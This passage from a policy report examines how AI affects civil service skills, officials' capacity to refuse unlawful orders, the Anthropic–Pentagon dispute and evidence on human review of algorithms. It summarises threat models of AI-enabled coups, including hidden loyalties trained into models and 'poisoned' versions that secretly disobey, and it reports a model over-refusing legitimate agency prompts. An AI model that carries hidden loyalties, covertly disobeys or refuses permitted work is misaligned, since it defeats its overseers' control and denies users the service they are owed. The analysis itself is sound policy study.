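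Šucha's model for this is aviation, where pilots keep practising flying by hand. In 2013, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge had suggested both methods for industrial plants, with operators taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, using a simulator.

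A benefits office could set aside one day a week for caseworkers to decide claims without the tool. In the simple model, this raises the share of work that people do from 20% to 36%, so skill would settle at only 36. The choice of claims matters more than the number of hours. If supervisors picked instructive claims for that day and discussed the results, and each claim taught as much as three ordinary ones, skill would settle at about 76.

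Caseworkers' practice should not harm claimants. If the tool is more accurate than the caseworker, a person whose claim is decided on a day without it may get a worse decision. The office can avoid this by having caseworkers practise on closed files, as airline pilots do in simulators, or by having the caseworker record her decision first and then compare it with the tool's before the letter goes out.

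## Who can still refuse: officials, suppliers and AI systems

Caseworkers who stay in practice can tell when a decision is wrong, but a minister may order them to carry it out anyway. Governments that wanted to act unlawfully have usually needed many people to help, and some of those people have refused, stalled or told a journalist. AI reduces the number of people a government needs, and the government can also use it to monitor those who remain.

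### Why the number of people matters

In March 1920, soldiers and nationalist politicians led by Wolfgang Kapp seized the government quarter in Berlin. The coup collapsed within days, after officials in the ministries refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank would not pay him, and a general strike stopped the trains.

Refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. But the refusals alerted the public, and the outcry forced the president to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

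The chance that someone refuses or discloses an unlawful order depends heavily on how many people it needs. For a rough calculation, suppose each person has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the order needs 200 people, the chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI agents do most of the work and the order needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 82%. Surveillance makes each person less likely to object, and the last column assumes that it cuts each person's chance of objecting to 0.5%.

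| People the order needs | Chance that someone objects, at 2% each | Chance that someone objects, at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |

The percentages are invented, and people don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others. A leader would also choose loyal people for the ten remaining jobs, so even 5% may be too high.

### Watching the officials who remain

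In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Stanford University researcher Maria Nagawa argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do, and that AI makes them easier to observe. Governments now gather more information about their staff, and software can combine and search files once kept in separate databases. A leader with little respect for democratic limits could then find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal.

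The tools would not have to be accurate to keep officials obedient. Suppose 100 of a government's 100,000 officials have leaked documents, and a model flags 80% of the leakers and 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 leakers and 4,995 other people, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. A benefits office that got these results would need to check every flag before acting on it. A leader who wants obedience may not care about the errors, because officials who cannot tell what triggers a flag will avoid anything that might.

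Governments also have good reasons to monitor their staff. The same merged records could expose an official who sells personal data or takes bribes, so a complete ban would protect corrupt officials along with honest ones. A narrower rule could let a named investigator search the records for evidence of a specific offence but forbid any standing loyalty score.

### Coups, drift and the narrow corridor

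In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the army later adopts. Or a few people in a company or government could get far stronger AI than anyone else and use it before others caught up.

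A coup still needs physical force, so the argument is weaker while people carry most of the weapons. It also depends on the plotters' opponents not having comparable AI, so Davidson and his co-authors want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone plotting it. On its account, states serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of the work and produces more of the tax revenue, the state needs its citizens less, and they also have less power to defend the elections and laws. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible on its own, and a government that held back could fall behind its rivals.

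Oil states offer a partial test of this. Many governments that rely on oil revenue have little reason to bargain with taxpayers, and are undemocratic. Norway has stayed democratic, but it already had strong institutions when it found oil. The comparison suggests that countries should strengthen oversight before they come to depend on AI.

A state can also become too weak. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society keep each other in check. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, could push a country out of this corridor on either side. The result could be a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone,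 or an "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot govern because private groups have better AI than it does. A ministry that refused to use AI at all could contribute to the second outcome.

Bullock and colleagues also give a reason to expect slow change: a state does not immediately become able to use the powerful AI its leader buys. In one field evaluation, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, yet the tax department still acted late and inconsistently.

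### The case against officials who resist

The calculation about 200 people also applies to lawful orders. If each of them has a 2% chance of obstructing a policy that voters chose, somebody almost certainly will. An official who secretly gets rid of a file acts on her own authority, and she can't be made to explain what she did because nobody knows about it. The Chilean officers who overthrew an elected president in 1973 were also refusing to obey him.

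The US Supreme Court greatly strengthened elected control of government agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of such agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling ended a precedent that had protected commissioners since 1935.

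Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that such officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them. Lucas and O’Neil (2026), conservative supporters of the ruling, put it more bluntly in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, describing the old precedent as a shield for officials whom even a president could not dismiss.

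The ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, so it does not by itself remove the job protections of ordinary civil servants. On the same day, the court ruled against the administration for trying to dismiss a Federal Reserve director without letting her argue her case (Bomboy (2026), *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Officials who can be dismissed still cannot be lawfully ordered to break the law.

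Roberts's argument is persuasive for ordinary policy. An official who dislikes a lawful tax cut should argue against it, then carry it out or resign. The argument is weaker for unlawful orders, because voters can punish a president only for what they find out, and they often find out from officials. The easiest resistance to defend is therefore open refusal of an unlawful order, with reasons given to a court, an inspector or a legislature. Nagawa also defends quieter resistance. The choice between open and quieter resistance depends largely on whether the courts and the legislature still work, because open refusal achieves little if the leader controls everyone who might hear the complaint.

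### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If software does the work of officials, the company that supplies it can also refuse. The AI company Anthropic did so in February 2026. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding that they should.

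In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to comply. If Anthropic still refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created mainly to keep hostile powers from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

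Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave technical and legal reasons. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, and he argued that legislators had not written existing law for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

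The Pentagon's main reason was democratic control, since voters choose the commander-in-chief but not Anthropic's leaders. It said it did not intend to use AI in either of the prohibited ways (Michigan Public, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026), but it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also had a practical worry. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would need to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not decisions in an operation.

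Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The government later retreated from this claim, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in late March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin stressed, however, that the Pentagon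 could choose any AI supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

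The same two judges had stressed at the hearing in May that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one called it "a fundamental black box". They have a point, but it applies to every supplier's language model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, and Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having lost the Pentagon's trust.

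The rulings concern different statutes, so neither cancels the other. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree.

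### What a supplier's refusal can do

Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. A supplier in that position learns of a breach only if someone inside the government reports it, so its refusal depends on officials and cannot replace theirs.

The Pentagon could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he shared Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. The public can still learn from a supplier's refusal, as it did from the Watergate resignations, but refusing may be expensive. Anthropic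 told the court that the measures, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude quickly. Trump gave it six months, during which it would keep using a product that Michael had called an unacceptable threat. In March the military was using Claude in operations in Iran, and its chief AI officer said that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September the Pentagon expected to move all classified AI work to other systems by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

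Staff have to learn a new system's faults as well as its functions, because every model fails in its own way. A researcher who studies automation bias told Scientific American that she feared a slightly higher risk of over-reliance at first. People would watch for Claude's mistakes and could miss the different ones its replacement made.

Civilian agencies lost access much faster. Trump posted his order at 3:47 on a Friday afternoon, and several agencies began blocking Claude the same day. If a benefits office had relied on the model to draft its decisions and its staff were out of practice at writing them, claimants would have felt the effects on Monday. The president, not the supplier, had withdrawn access, so dependence on AI can also increase a leader's power over the agencies below him.

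How a government installs a model affects who can take it away. A company can cut off a model it runs on its own computers. The Pentagon held copies that Anthropic could not change or shut down, so if Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon would have lost only new versions and support. That arrangement is safer for the state, but it leaves the supplier with almost no power to stop misuse.

### AI systems that refuse

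*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse instructions to break it. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that loyally commit any crime on request. Such agents would lack the fear of prison that may make a human accomplice hesitate. The paper considers the case for law-following design especially strong when agents exercise government power.

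Replacing 200 officials with 200 copies of one model would not recreate the check the officials provided. If each official independently has a 2% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 98%. If the model has the same 2% chance, the chance that any copy refuses stays close to 2%, because the copies will tend to make the same judgement. If developers have reliably trained the model to refuse such an order, though, every copy will refuse, and a leader cannot pressure them by threatening their pensions. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal with one update, which is much easier than replacing 200 people.

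Models also refuse requests they should accept. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. A model that wrongly refused to release emergency payments could do more harm than a slow caseworker.

Deciding who tells the model what is lawful is harder. A hypothetical AI agent at the Treasury, instructed in early March 2026 to cancel the department's access to Claude, would have complied if it had followed the government's lawyers. If it had followed rules set by Anthropic as its developer, one party to the dispute would have been deciding the case. Courts could settle the question properly, but only after months. Lin held that the president's directive was unlawful almost six months after that early March date, and the appeals court upheld the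 Pentagon's related exclusion a month later.

Soldiers generally have to refuse obviously unlawful orders, such as to shoot prisoners, and may presume that others are lawful. An AI agent could follow a similar rule and refuse to alter vote counts, or to keep someone detained after a court has ordered their release. In doubtful cases it could pause and refer the order to a lawyer outside the department, with a deadline for an answer. Robodebt's income averaging was probably not obviously unlawful enough to justify outright refusal, but a referral could have brought the lawyers' 2014 warning to someone who was not looking for savings.

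The agent should also refuse openly. The Pentagon feared that a poisoned model would secretly disobey, and a buyer cannot plan around limits that it discovers during an operation. Developers can reduce this fear by publishing the rules for refusal and letting the buyer test them before installation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before they approve it.

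### Comparing the remedies

Governments could preserve some ability to refuse by protecting the people who still do the work, or by changing how they obtain AI.

| Remedy | Whose power to refuse it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Officials who report unlawful acts | Time spent on mistaken or malicious reports |
| Minimum human sign-off for coercive acts | Officials who must approve them | Slower enforcement of valid laws |
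| Several suppliers | Nobody's, though it protects the state's access to AI | Staff must learn the faults of several systems |
| A publicly owned model | Whoever sets the model's rules | Building the model and keeping it up to date |

Whistleblower laws usually protect people after they have reported something. A government that uses AI to predict who might speak out could move those people to jobs where they would have little to report. Nagawa wants the laws that protect officials' autonomy updated to cover data used in this way. One option is to ban loyalty scores, which would work better if an outside inspector could see every search of staff records. But whistleblowers can report only what they see, which may be very little if AI agents do most of the work.

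To keep people involved, the law could require a named official to approve each detention, eviction or debt demand. If each approval had taken ten minutes, Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week would have required about 90 full-time officials. The requirement would also slow lawful enforcement, but it would limit coercion to what the available officials were willing to approve. Software permissions could stop an AI agent from acting without that approval.

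A government with several AI suppliers still has a system if it loses one, and the Pentagon is now pursuing this arrangement. But having several suppliers also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore. A legislature could solve that problem by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that they apply to every supplier. This would also answer the Pentagon's best objection, because elected representatives would set the limits instead of a company.

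If the model were publicly owned, no company could withdraw access or dictate terms, but the executive might control both the orders and whether the system refuses them. An independent body could set the rules for refusal. In the United States, however, *Trump v. Slaughter* means that Congress could not protect the head of that body from dismissal if the body exercised executive power. Congress could instead use its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, but the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. The auditor could test whether the model refuses unlawful orders and publish the results, but the executive would still control the model.

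## Human review: when a person in the loop improves the result

Human review means a person examines an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change the result. The Home Office, the US State Department and the US tax service all promise some form of it. A rule that a named official must approve every eviction limits how many evictions a government can carry out, but the official may still approve the wrong ones. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct decisions.

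### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the benefits office's system proposes decisions on 10,000 claims and gets 10% of them wrong. Caseworkers review every claim and notice half of the 1,000 errors. They act on only 80% of those, because sometimes a supervisor disagrees or the deadline passes, so they correct 400 errors and leave 600. They also overturn 5% of the 9,000 correct proposals, which adds 450 new errors. The office ends up with 1,050 wrong decisions, or 10.5%, compared with 10% if nobody had reviewed the claims.

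In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *s* the share of cases that people review, *n* the chance that they notice an error, *a* the chance that they act on it, and *f* the rate at which they spoil correct outputs, then:

final error rate = *e* − *s* × [*e* × *n* × *a* − (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Review helps only if the errors it removes (*e* × *n* × *a*) outnumber the errors it adds ((1 − *e*) × *f*). In the example, this means caseworkers would have to turn fewer than about 4.4% of the correct proposals into errors. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

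| Change to the example | Error rate before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 400 | 450 | 10.5% |
| Caseworkers notice 80% of errors | 10% | 640 | 450 | 8.1% |
| Caseworkers spoil only 1% of correct decisions | 10% | 400 | 90 | 6.9% |
| The system is better | 5% | 200 | 475 | 7.75% |
| The system is worse | 20% | 800 | 400 | 16% |
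| Caseworkers see only the 2,000 riskiest claims, which contain half the errors | 10% | 200 | 75 | 8.75% |

When an office's software becomes more accurate, its caseworkers have fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. A review process that improved results when it was introduced could therefore make them worse after a software upgrade, even if the caseworkers work exactly as before.

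The formula gives every error equal weight. If the 400 corrected errors were wrongful evictions and the 450 new ones were small overpayments, the review would be well worth having. A claimant may also value having someone explain the decision, which an error rate does not measure.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias makes a reviewer less likely to notice an error. It takes two forms. A caseworker may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or she may follow the system's proposal even though a payslip in the file contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on a system. *Computer Says No* (2021) explains that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information.

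The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject good advice and so raises the rate of spoiled outputs. It may be the more common tendency. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Although the cadets followed incorrect advice less often than the public, they do not seem to have been any more willing to accept correct advice.

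Reviewers may also follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it does not, which the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call "selective adherence". Their three experiments in the Netherlands found no automation bias, since participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

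### When the tool knows more than the reviewer

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants from past cases. All the defendants had been released before trial, so the researchers knew what each had gone on to do. Some participants also saw a risk model's prediction.

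Participants without the model gave a false alarm for 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble. The rate was 14.8% for participants who saw the model's predictions and 10.1% for the model alone. People can therefore correctly cite the experiment as evidence that advice improves human judgement, if they compare participants who had advice with those who had none, or that humans spoil good advice, if they compare participants who had advice with the model.

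More confident participants performed slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people would have unaided, its influence on participants' estimates was about 26% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The participants were not judges, and no one's freedom depended on their answers. They also had little to add to the model, because they saw only the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge hears from the lawyers and can ask questions.

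Skilled professionals showed a similar pattern with a language model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

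The published counts also imply that the model alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions the model got right. If the doctors are treated as reviewers of the model, they corrected about a third of its errors and replaced about a tenth of its correct answers with wrong ones. Their review raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%, even though the model greatly helped the doctors.

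Citations improved some decisions and made others worse. When the model was right and a doctor was wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 2 of 25 if none did. This second comparison covers only 48 cases. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, and a doctor who already doubted her answer may have read the source more generously.

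The model in this test, Llama 4 Scout, was far from the best available. With better models, rejecting correct answers will do more harm.

### Judges who decide bail

The best-known experiment with a real judge took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge decides at a first hearing whether a defendant must deposit cash to be released before trial. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

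The tool's recommendations had little opportunity to change the judge's decisions. Those decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in 75.5% when the judge had, a net shift of about one decision in 18. Following the tool alone would probably have produced worse results than the judge did, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

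In a trial like this, nobody can observe whether a defendant who had to pay would have missed court if released without payment. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each, *U*, would miss court if released without payment.

- Without advice, the judge releases 800 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. The other *U* − 150 who would have missed it are among the 200 who had to pay. The judge therefore demanded cash unnecessarily from 200 − (*U* − 150) people, or 350 − *U*.
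- With advice, the judge releases 780, and 140 miss court. By the same reasoning, the judge demanded cash unnecessarily from 220 − (*U* − 140) people, or 360 − *U*.

Subtracting one result from the other cancels *U*. In this invented example, the advice prevented ten missed hearings but led to ten more unnecessary demands for cash, so the total number of mistakes did not change.

The Wisconsin trial appears to have tested a single decision-maker. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the tool, and a summary of the trial's final report by Griffin, Danser and colleagues refers to a commissioner. The summary also describes modest shifts towards the tool's recommendations, with no matching change in new crime. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about one person but weak evidence about judges in general. *Triage Score* (2026) uses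 data from a second randomised trial, in Utah, to assess the same tool and try to improve it.

When one judge handles both groups, the judge may also learn from the scores in some cases and apply the lesson to the others, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. An earlier test found no sign of this in the Wisconsin data, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Most trials therefore cannot show whether reviewers become complacent, learn the tool's faults or begin to ignore it.

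Judges also differ widely in how well they override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

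Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that the better judges in that study were less likely than the rest to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether they will cause trouble before trial. But the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people.

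Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found little sign that judges rely on them too much. Judges often override the scores, which have had modest effects at most. In Virginia, judges paid less attention to a sentencing tool over time. This is good evidence against the fear that officials will automatically obey a score, but it mostly concerns simple statistical tools in American courts. The review left out software that summarises or drafts documents. Judges also have secure jobs and a tradition of making up their own minds, which a caseworker with a daily target may lack.

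### Social workers who knew more than the tool

The clearest success comes from a child protection agency in the United States, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations, in which the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others. The score estimated the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. About 170 workers took part, which makes the trial much broader than the one in Wisconsin.

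Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same overall share of families. Gaps in harm between groups, such as children from richer and poorer families, roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant.

The workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not do this simply by investigating the families with the highest scores, since investigations of high-scoring children did not increase overall. Notes from their meetings show that teams with the score talked more about matters it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report, which may explain the improvement. The score appears to have saved them the work of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

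Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because, for legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided. The trial also covered only one agency, and hospital records capture only some child abuse and neglect.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* supports the finding that social workers can use their own judgement rather than simply follow a score. It studied a child-abuse hotline where a scoring tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

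| Study and measure | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen: false alarms | 17.7% | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues: wrong answers | 29.2% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues: misjudged bail cases | Baseline | Probably worse | No significant change |
| Grimon and Mills: injury admissions | Baseline | Probably worse than workers with the tool | 21% lower |

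In the first two studies, people had little information that the tool lacked, and their changes made its results worse. The social workers had information about the current allegation that was not in the score. Four studies of different tasks cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that an agency should ask what information its reviewers will have that the system lacks. A caseworker is more likely to improve the result if they can telephone an employer than if they see only the system's proposal and the same three data fields it used.

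### Can review make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies have two faults. They assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, when most of the evidence suggests they cannot do so reliably. They also give agencies a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a bad system and harder to hold its vendor, or the officials who chose it, responsible for any harm it causes.

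In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. It required a written warning about the tool's limits and stressed that courts should use their discretion. This safeguard depends on judges being able to tell when a score is accurate. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments could not tell when a model was accurate, so a general warning might not have helped them, and judges may have the same difficulty.

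The child protection trial weakens Green's first claim, because its social workers used a score well. But Green's second claim still holds. The social workers' success came from a particular arrangement of teams, information and time, which a policy that merely requires "human oversight" does not guarantee. An agency could meet that requirement on paper by putting a tired clerk in front of a screen, and then blame the clerk when something goes wrong.

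Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require agencies to justify using one at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit this justification for public approval. This could delay useful systems, and a small local office may not have the staff to run a trial. But it puts the burden of proof on the agencies that want to rely on review, and they could often meet it cheaply by testing reviewers on a few hundred closed cases.

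### When an agency cannot afford reviewers

Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026. He said that after cuts the department no longer had the staff or contract support for it. Will reported that Rojas would instead have agents do the work and then report back. He would allow this only with minimal permissions, thorough risk management and continuous monitoring of the networks.

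At a conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, which leaves the adult responsible for the consequences. Other officials there described different safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, uses only selected models and monitors them continuously.

Rojas works on computer systems and security, so his remark doesn't show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food aid. He was open about the shortage. An agency that keeps a review step nobody has time to carry out gets the false security that Green describes.

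An agency with too few reviewers can still choose how to use them. Suppose the benefits office has 500 hours to review its 10,000 proposals. It could spend three minutes on each claim, or fifteen minutes on each of the 2,000 riskiest. The last row of the first table shows why the second option may be better, even without the benefit of the extra time. The office could select claims in which two documents conflict, or in which the system proposes to cut an award. It should also review a small random sample of the rest, as it would when checking for fraud.

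### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to find errors, and an office can measure how much. It could give caseworkers closed files that contain known mistakes, allowing some three minutes per file, others ten and others twenty. If caseworkers find far more errors in ten minutes than in three, but few more in twenty, the office should plan for ten minutes per case. If it can't give each case that long, it should review fewer cases or stop calling the review a safeguard.

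They also need the original record, because the doctors' experience with citations suggests that links chosen by the model aren't enough. The doctors judged that only about 61% of the individual sources supported the answer they accompanied, yet a source that looked supportive could lead them to abandon a correct answer.

Reviewers also seem to do better when they form their own view before seeing the algorithm's. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score to online participants. 1,156 people predicted defendants' behaviour, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants saw the score at once, while others made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score.

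| Measure | Saw the score at once | Predicted before seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between unaided people and the model that participants closed, defendants | 46% | 60% |
| The same share, loans | 68% | 82% |
| Extra influence of higher risk scores when the defendant was Black, on a scale where 1 means full reliance | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The gain in accuracy was small in absolute terms, about 1% of the prediction score for both tasks. Part of it came from learning, because participants who had seen earlier scores made better first predictions on later cases. Two popular remedies did not improve accuracy. One was explaining which facts had raised or lowered the score. The other, telling people the outcome after each case, made them less accurate because many began to predict 0% or 100%.

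Recording a first view takes time, since the caseworker has to decide the claim before she sees the proposal. The office could require it for decisions that would stop someone's income and for a random sample of the others. It would not fully solve the problem either, since the doctors recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

Managers can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. A benefits office could add a few deliberately wrong proposals to each week's work and block them from taking effect. If a caseworker catches 28 of 40 planted errors, the office can estimate that she catches about 70%, give or take 14 percentage points. For a whole team tested on 400 planted errors, the margin is about 4.5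 points. If the planted errors don't include difficult ones, such as an omitted fact, the test will show only that people can spot obvious mistakes.

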